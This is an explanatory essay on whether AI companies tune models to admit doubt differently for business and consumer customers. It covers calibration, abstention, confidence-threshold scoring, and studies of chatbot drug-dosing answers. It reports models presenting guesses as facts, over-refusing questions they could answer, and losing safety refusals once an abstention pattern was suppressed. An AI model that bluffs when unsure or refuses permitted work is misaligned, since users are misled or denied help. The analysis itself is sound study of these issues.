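# Do AI companies set different standards of honesty for business and consumer customers?

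## Honesty, confidence and the customers of AI companies

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer large language models, programs that write text in reply to a request, to both consumers and businesses. Consumers use chat apps, often for free. Businesses buy accounts for their staff or build the models into their own products. The models sometimes get things wrong for both kinds of customer, and companies have some control over whether an unsure model guesses, warns the reader or declines to answer. Some commentators expect companies to make business models admit doubt and consumer models answer everything with confidence.

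Such a difference might appear in answers about drug doses. Suppose a young woman's kidneys stopped working yesterday, and someone asks two products how much cefepime, an antibiotic, she should get. A free chat app gives a dose in grams and an interval in hours. A tool that a hospital bought for its staff searches the hospital's dosing guidelines, finds nothing about such patients, and replies that the guidelines do not contain the answer.

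The exchange is imaginary, but OpenAI sells both kinds of product. It launched ChatGPT Health, for patients, one day before ChatGPT for Healthcare, for hospitals (AJMC, 2026). The hospital product can connect to an organisation's files so that answers reflect its approved policies, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

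The exchange doesn't establish that the hospital tool is the more honest of the two. The dose given on the phone may be right, and the model may have had good grounds for it. The hospital may have set up its tool to answer only from the guidelines, in which case the reply doesn't show how sure the underlying model was. Comparing the products requires separating accuracy, calibration, hedging, abstention and refusal, which people often confuse when they call AI "reliable" or "cautious".

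### Being right and knowing it

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put questions much like this one to real products. Between July and September 2025, six investigators entered three cases about antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys into six chatbots and collected 18 responses from each. The team compared the doses with its own consensus reading of the medical literature and recorded whether each response acknowledged any uncertainty about the chatbot's ability to answer.

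| Chatbot | Doses in agreement with the literature | Responses that acknowledged uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence (for clinicians) | 94.3% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.3% | 18 of 18 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 69.3% | 1 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 50% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 27.9% | 6 of 18 |

How often a model agreed with the literature had little to do with how often it expressed doubt. Claude and Copilot agreed with the literature equally often, yet all of Claude's responses expressed doubt and only one of Copilot's did. The investigators used free versions, except that two of them reached Copilot through an institutional subscription. They did not evaluate paid or enterprise products, so the study does not compare customer groups. It also covered only three cases, and newer models have come out since.

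The middle column measures accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. For example, if it gets 90 of 100 questions right but gives 60% confidence every time, its confidence is much too low. A model that gets only 40 right and gives 40% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

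Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence will help users separate its correct answers from its errors. Suppose a model answers 69 of 100 questions correctly and states 69% confidence on each. A second model also gets 69 right, but it states 95% confidence on 60 of the questions (57 of them right) and 30% on the other 40 (12 right). Both are well calibrated and equally accurate. A doctor who acts only on the second model's 95% answers will use 57 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. The doctor can't filter the first model's answers this way, because they all have the same stated confidence.

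Chatbots can misjudge their own accuracy by a wide margin. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had four chatbots identify hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right, but it got fewer than one right on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14.4 right. The models in that study are old, but the result shows why a confidence figure needs checking against actual performance.

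A model's "confidence" can mean either the number it states when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct, or a measure based on the probabilities it computes as it generates each word. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured both and found that each helps to predict whether a model will decline to answer, although the stated number is a poorer guide to accuracy. Seifried (2026) cautions in *What if AI Knew When to Say "I Don't Know"?* that a paragraph can be false as a whole even if the model computed a high probability for each word. So a claim that a company's business product is "better calibrated" than its consumer app means little unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured. Someone reading a chat app's answer usually has neither number and has to go by the wording.

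### Hedging, abstention and refusal

Hedging means giving an answer while saying that it may be wrong. Seifried points out that models produce phrases like "I'm not sure" all the time, and that the hard part is producing them when doubt is warranted. All 18 Claude responses in the antibiotic test acknowledged uncertainty. This was candid, but because every response carried a warning, a doctor could not use the warnings to tell which doses to distrust. Hambrick and colleagues also observed that the acknowledgements did not reliably come with better doses.

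For the same reason, fewer hedges don't necessarily mean less honesty. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to reduce unnecessary "caveats", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The update helped readers if it removed caveats only from correct answers, but if it also removed them from uncertain ones, it presented guesses as facts. The notes don't include the figures needed to tell which happened.

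A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. If the model had added "this is a guess", the dates would still have been wrong, but they would have been hedged errors rather than hallucinations. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt, which would include a guess that happened to be correct.

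In the birthday example, the model should have abstained, which means declining to answer because it does not know the answer well enough. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual grounds for abstention: missing evidence, a false premise, a question too vague to answer, or a limit to the model's knowledge. The imaginary hospital tool abstained because it lacked evidence. But as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and nobody would pay for it.

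Refusal, unlike abstention, means declining a request because it is harmful or disallowed. Lim and colleagues stress that a model may refuse even when it is able to comply. Users often can't tell the two apart, because "I can't help with that" fits both. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that Gemini, given the same questions about cancer drugs three times each, sometimes gave no answer on one, two or all three attempts. The missing answers might reflect doubt or a rule about medical advice. ChatRTX, a chatbot from the chip maker Nvidia, is a clearer case of refusal. In August 2024 it declined all questions about drugs or medical treatments, whether or not it could have answered them, and *Testing the knowledge of artificial intelligence chatbots in pharmacology* had to drop it from the comparison.

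Researchers do not always distinguish between a model expressing uncertainty and a model refusing on grounds of harm. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for both and for a range of behaviour in between, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. A single model can also be both too cautious and too confident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models declined questions they could have answered and confidently answered questions that had no answer.

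Abstaining when unsure and refusing harmful requests serve different purposes, but they are not necessarily separate inside a model. When Lim and colleagues suppressed the internal pattern behind abstention in three openly available models, the models answered between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful requests, many of which they would otherwise have declined. The models were small and the technique is a laboratory method, but the result suggests that a company that made a model readier to guess would need to check its safety refusals afterwards.

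"Cautious" can mean admitting doubt or avoiding risky subjects. OpenAI treats the two separately in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) named expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's own mistakes, and reserved refusal or extra caution for certain harmful instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision lists honesty and harm minimization as two of its five values, and that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Of the two kinds of caution, only admitting doubt bears on whether companies hold their products to different standards of honesty. For example, a business product that refuses every medical question is more restrictive than a consumer app that answers them,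 but it may be no more honest.

### The customers, and where their answers can diverge

"Business" and "consumer" are rough labels for at least five customer tiers, meaning groups of customers who get a product on the same terms:

- people who use a free chat app, sometimes without signing in
- individuals who pay for a personal plan
- organisations that buy a business plan, with an administrator who decides what the staff can use
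- developers who reach the model through an API, the interface for building a company's model into other software
- people who use the products that those developers build

People who use an AI model through another company's product complicate the contrast between business and consumer customers. A traveller who uses an airline's support chatbot is a consumer, but the AI company's customer is the airline, which can influence how the chatbot answers. One organisation can also belong to several tiers. A hospital can buy ChatGPT for Healthcare for its doctors and build a separate application through the API. Since November 2026, the API has offered healthcare configurations that don't require a ChatGPT for Healthcare account, according to the copy of OpenAI's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

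Answers can differ between these groups in four places, most obviously in the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for users on paid plans but not for free users. Differences between models don't always favour those who pay. According to Releasebot, in October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users and subscribers to the low-priced Go plan, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

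Two customers using the same model can have different system prompts, which are instructions that the AI company or a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A default is what a model does unless told otherwise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a large set of defaults that customers can change and a small set of rules that they can't. A hospital's developer might write "answer only from the attached guidelines", which would be enough to produce the reply in the imaginary exchange.

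Answers also depend on the tools and filters around the model. Tools let the model search the web or a set of documents. Filters are separate programs that check a request or a draft answer and can block it. With tools, the model can tie an answer to documents or search results so that a reader can check it, which the industry calls grounding. ChatGPT for Healthcare includes a medical literature search with citations, which ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's general product for large organisations, lacks. Administrators can turn that search on for some groups of staff but not others, so a doctor and a billing clerk at the same hospital may get different answers to the same question.

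The fourth place is the contract, which settles matters such as what the company may do with a customer's data. It affects answers only indirectly, by determining what information the model can use. American hospitals, for instance, need a special agreement with any supplier that handles patient records. OpenAI's agreement does not cover a feature called improved memory, which is off by default in its hospital product.

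### Whether companies do it, and whether they could

Whether AI companies apply different standards of honesty to different customer tiers is a separate question from whether they could, though the two are easily confused. Evidence that a company could make its consumer app bluff is not evidence that it has.

A company has a double standard of honesty if its product, given equal knowledge and evidence, admits doubt to one group of customers and hides it from another. Different answers alone don't prove a double standard. If paying customers get a larger model that knows more about antibiotics, they will see fewer errors even if the company applies the same standard to everyone.

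Chance variation makes this hard to test from outside. When one investigator in the antibiotic study put the same case to the same chatbot three times, the recommended daily dose varied by 469% on average for ChatGPT and by 50% for OpenEvidence. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study of older patients, found that results were highly reproducible at two points in time, but that the quality of the answers depended on the language of the question. If someone asks a free app and a business product one question each, and gets a dose from one and "I don't know" from the other, the difference may reflect company policy or chance. A fair test would repeat many questions in both products, in the same language and with the same documents available.

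Companies' ability to maintain two standards depends partly on whether it is technically possible to set a model's confidence threshold separately for each group of customers. The model abstains instead of answering when its confidence is below this threshold.

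## How a model can be set to guess more or less

Most tests of language models in effect set the confidence threshold at zero, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI, argue that this is why models still guess despite extensive training meant to stop it. They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the threshold in the question. An AI company could put the same instruction in a system prompt, with a different threshold for each customer tier.

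### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The usual test gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never a model's best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

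*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

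Such rankings matter because developers use test scores to choose their data and methods and to decide which version of a model to keep. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a bluff can still score higher than "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for declining in four other popular benchmarks either, but notes that the benefit of guessing depends on the type of question. Even a blind guess has a decent chance of being right on a multiple-choice test, whereas on an open-answer question guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

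This argument explains why a model guesses when it lacks an answer, but not why it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues trace many of these gaps to facts that appear only once in the training data, such as a birthday in a single obituary, and better grading wouldn't supply those facts.

### The threshold formula

Kalai and colleagues would add a line to each question telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. They would also include the scoring in that line: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

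That penalty makes the threshold the right place to stop guessing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = [p(1 − t) − t(1 − p)]/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The bottom of the fraction is positive, so the score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Since abstaining scores zero, the model should answer when p exceeds t and abstain when it falls short. At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the expected score is simply p, which is ordinary grading. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

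A customer can also work out the threshold, t, from the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, then t/(1 − t) = c, so t = c/(1 + c). A student who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good should want a threshold of 0.5. A hospital that thinks a wrong dose is 19 times as harmful as a right dose is useful should want 0.95.

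The formula includes no penalty for abstaining, but abstaining often has a downside. If "I don't know" means a doctor must spend ten minutes with a reference book, and a is the penalty in points for that lost time, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and a = 1, it drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% on 20 of them, 85% on another 20, and 65%, 45% and 25% on the remaining three groups of 20. If it answers everything, it gets 19, 17, 13, 9 and 5 right in the five groups, or 63 in all. With a higher confidence threshold, it answers only the groups above it.

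| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63 | 37 | 0 | 63 | −48 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 11 | 40 | 49 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 19 | 16 |

Raising the setting from 0 to 0.75 avoids 33 errors and loses 27 right answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how heavily errors are penalized, which differs between the last two columns. An AI company could run the same model at 0 in a free chat app and at 0.75 in a hospital tool. The model would have the same knowledge and confidence in both, but app users would see 37 errors and hospital staff would see 4.

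The app wouldn't have to hide its doubts. It could give all 100 answers and mark the 40 least certain as guesses.

The example depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated. If the model put 95% confidence on every answer, the hospital would receive all 37 errors even with a threshold of 0.75.

### Tests that charge for wrong answers

Some newer benchmarks do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one whose main index counts a wrong answer as worse than an abstention. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and business, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), and its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. That prompt gives no numerical threshold, but *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, uses two versions of a prompt that do. One gives 3 points for a right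 answer, takes 1 for a wrong one, and tells the model to answer if it is more than 25% confident. The other gives 1 point, takes 4, and sets the threshold at 80%. Both match the formula, which gives t = 0.25 when the penalty is a third of the reward and t = 0.8 when it is four times the reward.

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and guessing separately, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The website Live in the Future reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since succeeded by newer models, scored 57% on accuracy, a record at the time, with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, so out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstained on about 6. Its threshold for answering was close to zero, even though the prompt had asked it to admit when it didn't know.

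### Telling a model the threshold

If a model could follow any confidence threshold it was given, a company could make it guess more or less for each customer tier by changing the number in that tier's system prompt. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to follow such thresholds "behavioral calibration", and in 2025 they left open whether existing models had it.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,319 school mathematics problems, 1,273 medical exam questions and 448 graduate-level science questions. Each model went through every set five times, once with no stated penalty for a wrong answer and once each with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. The prompts offered "I don't know" as a reply, and those with a penalty told the model to maximise its expected score. At a penalty of 100, that means the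 model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

No model abstained on the medical questions at any penalty. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, so even the most accurate model would have lost about five points per question at the highest penalty, whereas abstaining every time would have scored zero. Abstention was nearly as rare on school mathematics. Models abstained more on the science questions, which were harder. GPT-4o's abstention rate on these rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. In one transcript from the mathematics set, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, gave that reply, and then gave a wrong number anyway.

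Later models react more. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring stated in the prompt, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. The instruction did some good, too. With errors costing 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four models scored below zero, worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything. They moved in the right direction and not nearly far enough. (The questions differ from those in the earlier study, so some of the contrast may come from the test.)

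A prompt of this kind tells the model that it may abstain and sets a numerical threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effects of these separately, using 12 versions of small, openly available models and 500 factual questions. When Moon kept the threshold at 0.75 and added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when Moon raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. One model did this on 40% of the questions.

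Moon's models are much smaller than the ones companies sell, and in some families the larger model did better when Moon supplied the probability of being right and asked only for the decision. Still, the result is a reason to interpret abstention rates with caution. A business product that often replies "I don't know" may be responding to the wording of an instruction and not to the number beside it.

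The wording also has to suit the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o. With the same instruction, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction and found that 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%, where the model should nearly always abstain. A company that relied on such an instruction would have to test it again with every new model.

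Prompts are better at switching abstention on or off. When Kalai and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini the questions in SimpleQA, it gave no answer to 63.2% of them. When they told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, that figure fell to 1.5%. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Any company could make its consumer app more forthcoming in the same way, without further training.

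### Training the threshold into a model

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from training in which a model tries a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. This reward has the same flaw as right-or-wrong tests. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty is c in the formula, so training with a penalty of 10 aims at a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

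They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty:

| Penalty in training | Threshold it implies | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The lowest penalty removes almost half of the errors and loses only about one right answer in a hundred. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 is a much worse trade, because it removes another 2.5 errors per hundred questions but loses 19 right answers. If other models behave like this one, a company would have little reason to leave the penalty at zero, even in its consumer product, unless its users strongly dislike hearing "I don't know".

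How cautious a model can be and still answer questions depends on what it knows. The researchers trained an even smaller model on medical questions, and it got only half right when it answered them all. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% of them and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on nearly all of them. This fits the formula, which requires 91% confidence at that penalty, because hardly any of the model's answers were that likely to be right. A logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

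These are separate models, one per penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model to read the penalty in its prompt and adjust. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over the whole range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried four versions of such training on Qwen3-14B, with only 504 questions, and found no consistent gain.

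Moon trained a small model called OLMo 3 on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it on others. It answered 17% of the questions at 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5, when it should have answered fewer. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly fixed the order: the model answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. In both versions, though, putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share answered at 0.75 to 93% or more. A developer might well add that sentence to a customer-service bot and so remove the caution that the business had paid for.

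All of this work used small models and modest budgets, and the big AI companies may do better in private. Ordinary model development already includes training models to abstain, though without an adjustable threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers devoted about 3% of its reinforcement learning to what they call knowledge calibration, which teaches the model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. They write that this moves the model along a line between confident errors and safe but unhelpful silence. Such training sets one point on that line as the starting point for every customer who gets the model.

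### Filtering the answers afterwards

A company can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. The simplest filter checks for consistency. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the user would get an abstention. For GPT-5, this cut right answers from 49% to 42% and wrong ones from about 44% to 14%. The filter takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it misses any mistake that the model repeats in both answers.

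A filter with an adjustable threshold needs a number for each answer. A common method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model gives to the word "True". This number is usually badly calibrated, so researchers correct it using questions whose answers they know. The filter then shows the answer if the corrected number exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold can never let more answers through, which is not guaranteed when changing a prompt. In Moon's tests, such a filter passed 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and the share of those that were right rose from 71% to 82% to 89%.

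Terven and colleagues improved on this by training a separate copy of the model only to judge answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per thousand questions, that is about 45 wrong answers either way, but roughly 264 right ones instead of 156.

Both filters got worse on unfamiliar questions. When Terven and colleagues moved theirs to a different question set without readjusting it, it scored worse than never answering. So did Moon's, at a threshold of 0.75, when it was corrected using trivia and tested on questions about subjects ranging from popular to obscure. On OLMo 3 at the same threshold, Moon's filter did worse than never answering when it had 100 known answers, and slightly better when it had 200. This probably favours business customers. A hospital pharmacy,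 for example, asks a fairly narrow range of questions and can supply a few hundred with checked answers, whereas people ask a consumer app about everything.

Training can also be combined with filtering. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method with a model trained to state its confidence after each mathematics answer, so that a simple rule outside the model could apply any threshold. The abstention rate rose from zero at a threshold of 0 to 54.7% at 0.91, but the control was coarse, since thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 gave almost identical results. At 0.91, this model got 42.7% of the problems right, compared with 62.9% for the copy trained for the corresponding penalty, with about the same number of errors.

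An AI company that wanted two tiers today could create them most cheaply with a model that abstains fairly readily and a line in the consumer app's system prompt asking for a best guess. A prompt would also be enough for a business that only wants more abstentions. A business that wants a particular threshold would need a filter adjusted to its own questions, or a separately trained model if enough customers wanted the same setting to justify one. Even then, the threshold would need checking, for example to confirm that a tool set to 0.75 gets at least three in four of its displayed answers right.

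## The argument that the market will split

An AI company could sell a cautious model to hospitals and a bolder one to the public, but it would need a reason to. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield offered one in September 2025, in an article for The Conversation titled *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing was responding to "Why Language Models Hallucinate" and its proposal that models answer only above a stated confidence threshold. He accepted that this would reduce hallucinations but argued that it wouldn't pay in a consumer product:

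- Consumers are used to getting an answer to almost anything, and would soon leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know".
- To estimate its confidence, a model has to work through several possible answers, which is expensive for a service that handles millions of queries a day.
- In supply chains, financial trading or medical diagnosis, a wrong answer can cost far more than the extra computation, so businesses will pay for it.
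- Consumer products dominate AI developers' priorities, so most development will keep favouring fast, confident answers.

If this argument is right, businesses will pay more for models that flag uncertain answers, while consumers will keep models that guess. Xing's evidence about consumers is one figure and one anecdote.

### How often a consumer app would say "I don't know"

Xing asks what would happen if ChatGPT declined to answer 30% of queries, and calls this a conservative estimate based on the analysis of training data in the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The paper contains no such estimate. The closest is a hypothetical case in which 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, and Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The paper mentions 30% only in connection with Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which every reported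 score was then below 30%.

The birthday case also can't be converted into a share of users' queries, so the 30% is Xing's own extrapolation. The case concerns a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. It covers only arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern, and many people ask a chat app for something else, such as a shorter version of an email.

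Abstention rates on tests such as SimpleQA also don't predict rates in everyday use, because their questions are much harder than typical ones. The rate in a real product would depend on what people asked and on the threshold for abstaining, which the company chooses.

Kalai and colleagues mention that a model that isn't sure can hedge, leave out details or ask the user a question instead of saying "I don't know". Under their definition of behavioral calibration, a model should give the most useful response that it is confident enough in. If it can't name the day of someone's birthday but is fairly sure of the season, it can say "sometime in autumn". An app that did this would give fewer uninformative replies than one that had to choose between an exact date and "I don't know".

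Xing's anecdote comes from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. When the system flagged its measurements as uncertain, users engaged with it less than when it showed confident readings, even if those readings later proved wrong. This is weak evidence that consumers will dislike doubt, because someone who checks an air-quality display wants a single number and can't ask a follow-up question. Other commentators disagree with Xing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that whoever builds a chatbot that doesn't make things up will win the most promising market of the era. Studies of users are better evidence than either opinion.

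### What it costs to estimate confidence

OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, dated 5 September 2025, predates Xing's article but seems to contradict him on computation. Kalai and colleagues write that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate". In their example, a question in Māori, a small model with no ability in the language can simply report that, whereas a model with some ability has to determine how confident it is.

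The paper supports this only in theory, and only for a weak kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration with a quantity called δ. They take all the texts to which the model assigns a probability above a certain cut-off, and δ is the difference between how often those texts occur in the model's output and in the training data. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing about the language. An appendix gives the example of securely encrypted messages, which no efficient program can decode. A model can still be calibrated about them by treating every possible message as equally likely. This takes little computation, but it doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

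More usefully, the same paper argues that base models tend to be calibrated without any special effort. If δ weren't close to zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and ordinary training already makes improvements that simple. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. So ordinary training provides at least some of the information about confidence with no extra work, and later training can damage it.

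OpenAI and Xing are also making different comparisons. OpenAI compares the cost of judging how confident to be with the cost of answering correctly. Xing compares a model that estimates its confidence with one that doesn't. Both can be correct. How much Xing's extra cost matters depends on the method. The consistency filter described earlier calls the model three times instead of once, which would be a serious expense in a free app. Training a model to abstain costs money once but adds little or nothing to the cost of each answer, and a line in the system prompt costs almost nothing.

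Computing costs are therefore a poor reason to expect consumer apps to guess when they are unsure, but a better reason to expect businesses to have finer control over when a model answers. Reliably enforcing a confidence threshold may require a filter or a separately trained model, which a hospital is more likely to pay for than a student.

### Expensive errors and cheap ones

Xing is right that some business errors are very costly, but this is true of particular tasks, not of business customers in general. Jasper, whose software helps marketing firms write pitches, had little reason to want a cautious model in 2023. Its president, Shane Orlick, told Fortune (2023) that hallucinations were "actually an added bonus", because customers got ideas they would never have had themselves. But a patient who asks a free app about a drug dose has as much to lose from a wrong answer as a hospital does.

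The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, so it could vary by question instead of by customer. In a talk on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala said the target threshold could change with the context. This wouldn't necessarily require several models. Kalai and colleagues argue that one model may be best at every threshold if someone tells it which one applies. Otherwise, a model that suits one threshold will answer too often or too rarely for another.

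Businesses have an advantage because they know what they will use the answers for. A hospital can tell its AI supplier that a wrong dose is much worse than no dose. A consumer app has to infer the stakes from the question, and "how much ibuprofen is too much?" might come from a worried parent or from someone writing a crime novel. This gives an AI company a reason to fit its business products more closely to their users' needs, but not to hide doubt in its consumer app.

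### Which customers pay for development

Xing's claim that consumer products dominate was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Consumers had accounted for 60% of revenue at the start of the year, and Friar had expected the two to be level only by the end of it. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses brought in more than half of revenue, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026, in Chinese).

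Xing wrote about development priorities, not revenue, but those priorities appear to have shifted too. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's "Spud" Targets Enterprise as CFO Friar Reports 40% Revenue Shift* puts the business share of revenue at roughly 20% when Friar joined in 2024. It also cites reports that OpenAI was moving computing power from Sora, its video product, to a model for professional work. This evidence is second-hand and concerns only one company.

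If businesses want caution and pay for most of the development, consumers might get a more cautious model too, because companies often use the same model for both. But a company with more business customers also has more to gain from charging them separately, and one way to do that is to keep the consumer version worse.

### Selling a worse version on purpose

Xing's argument rests on costs and on what consumers want. Economists have described another motive in their work on versioning, which is selling several versions of one product so that customers sort themselves by what they will pay. This motive could produce the same split even if admitting doubt were free and everyone liked it.

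In *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out what a monopolist should offer when some customers value quality more than others and it can't tell them apart. The customers who value quality most get the level that is best for them, given what it costs to provide. The others get lower quality than would be best for them, because a good cheap version would tempt the first group away from the expensive one.

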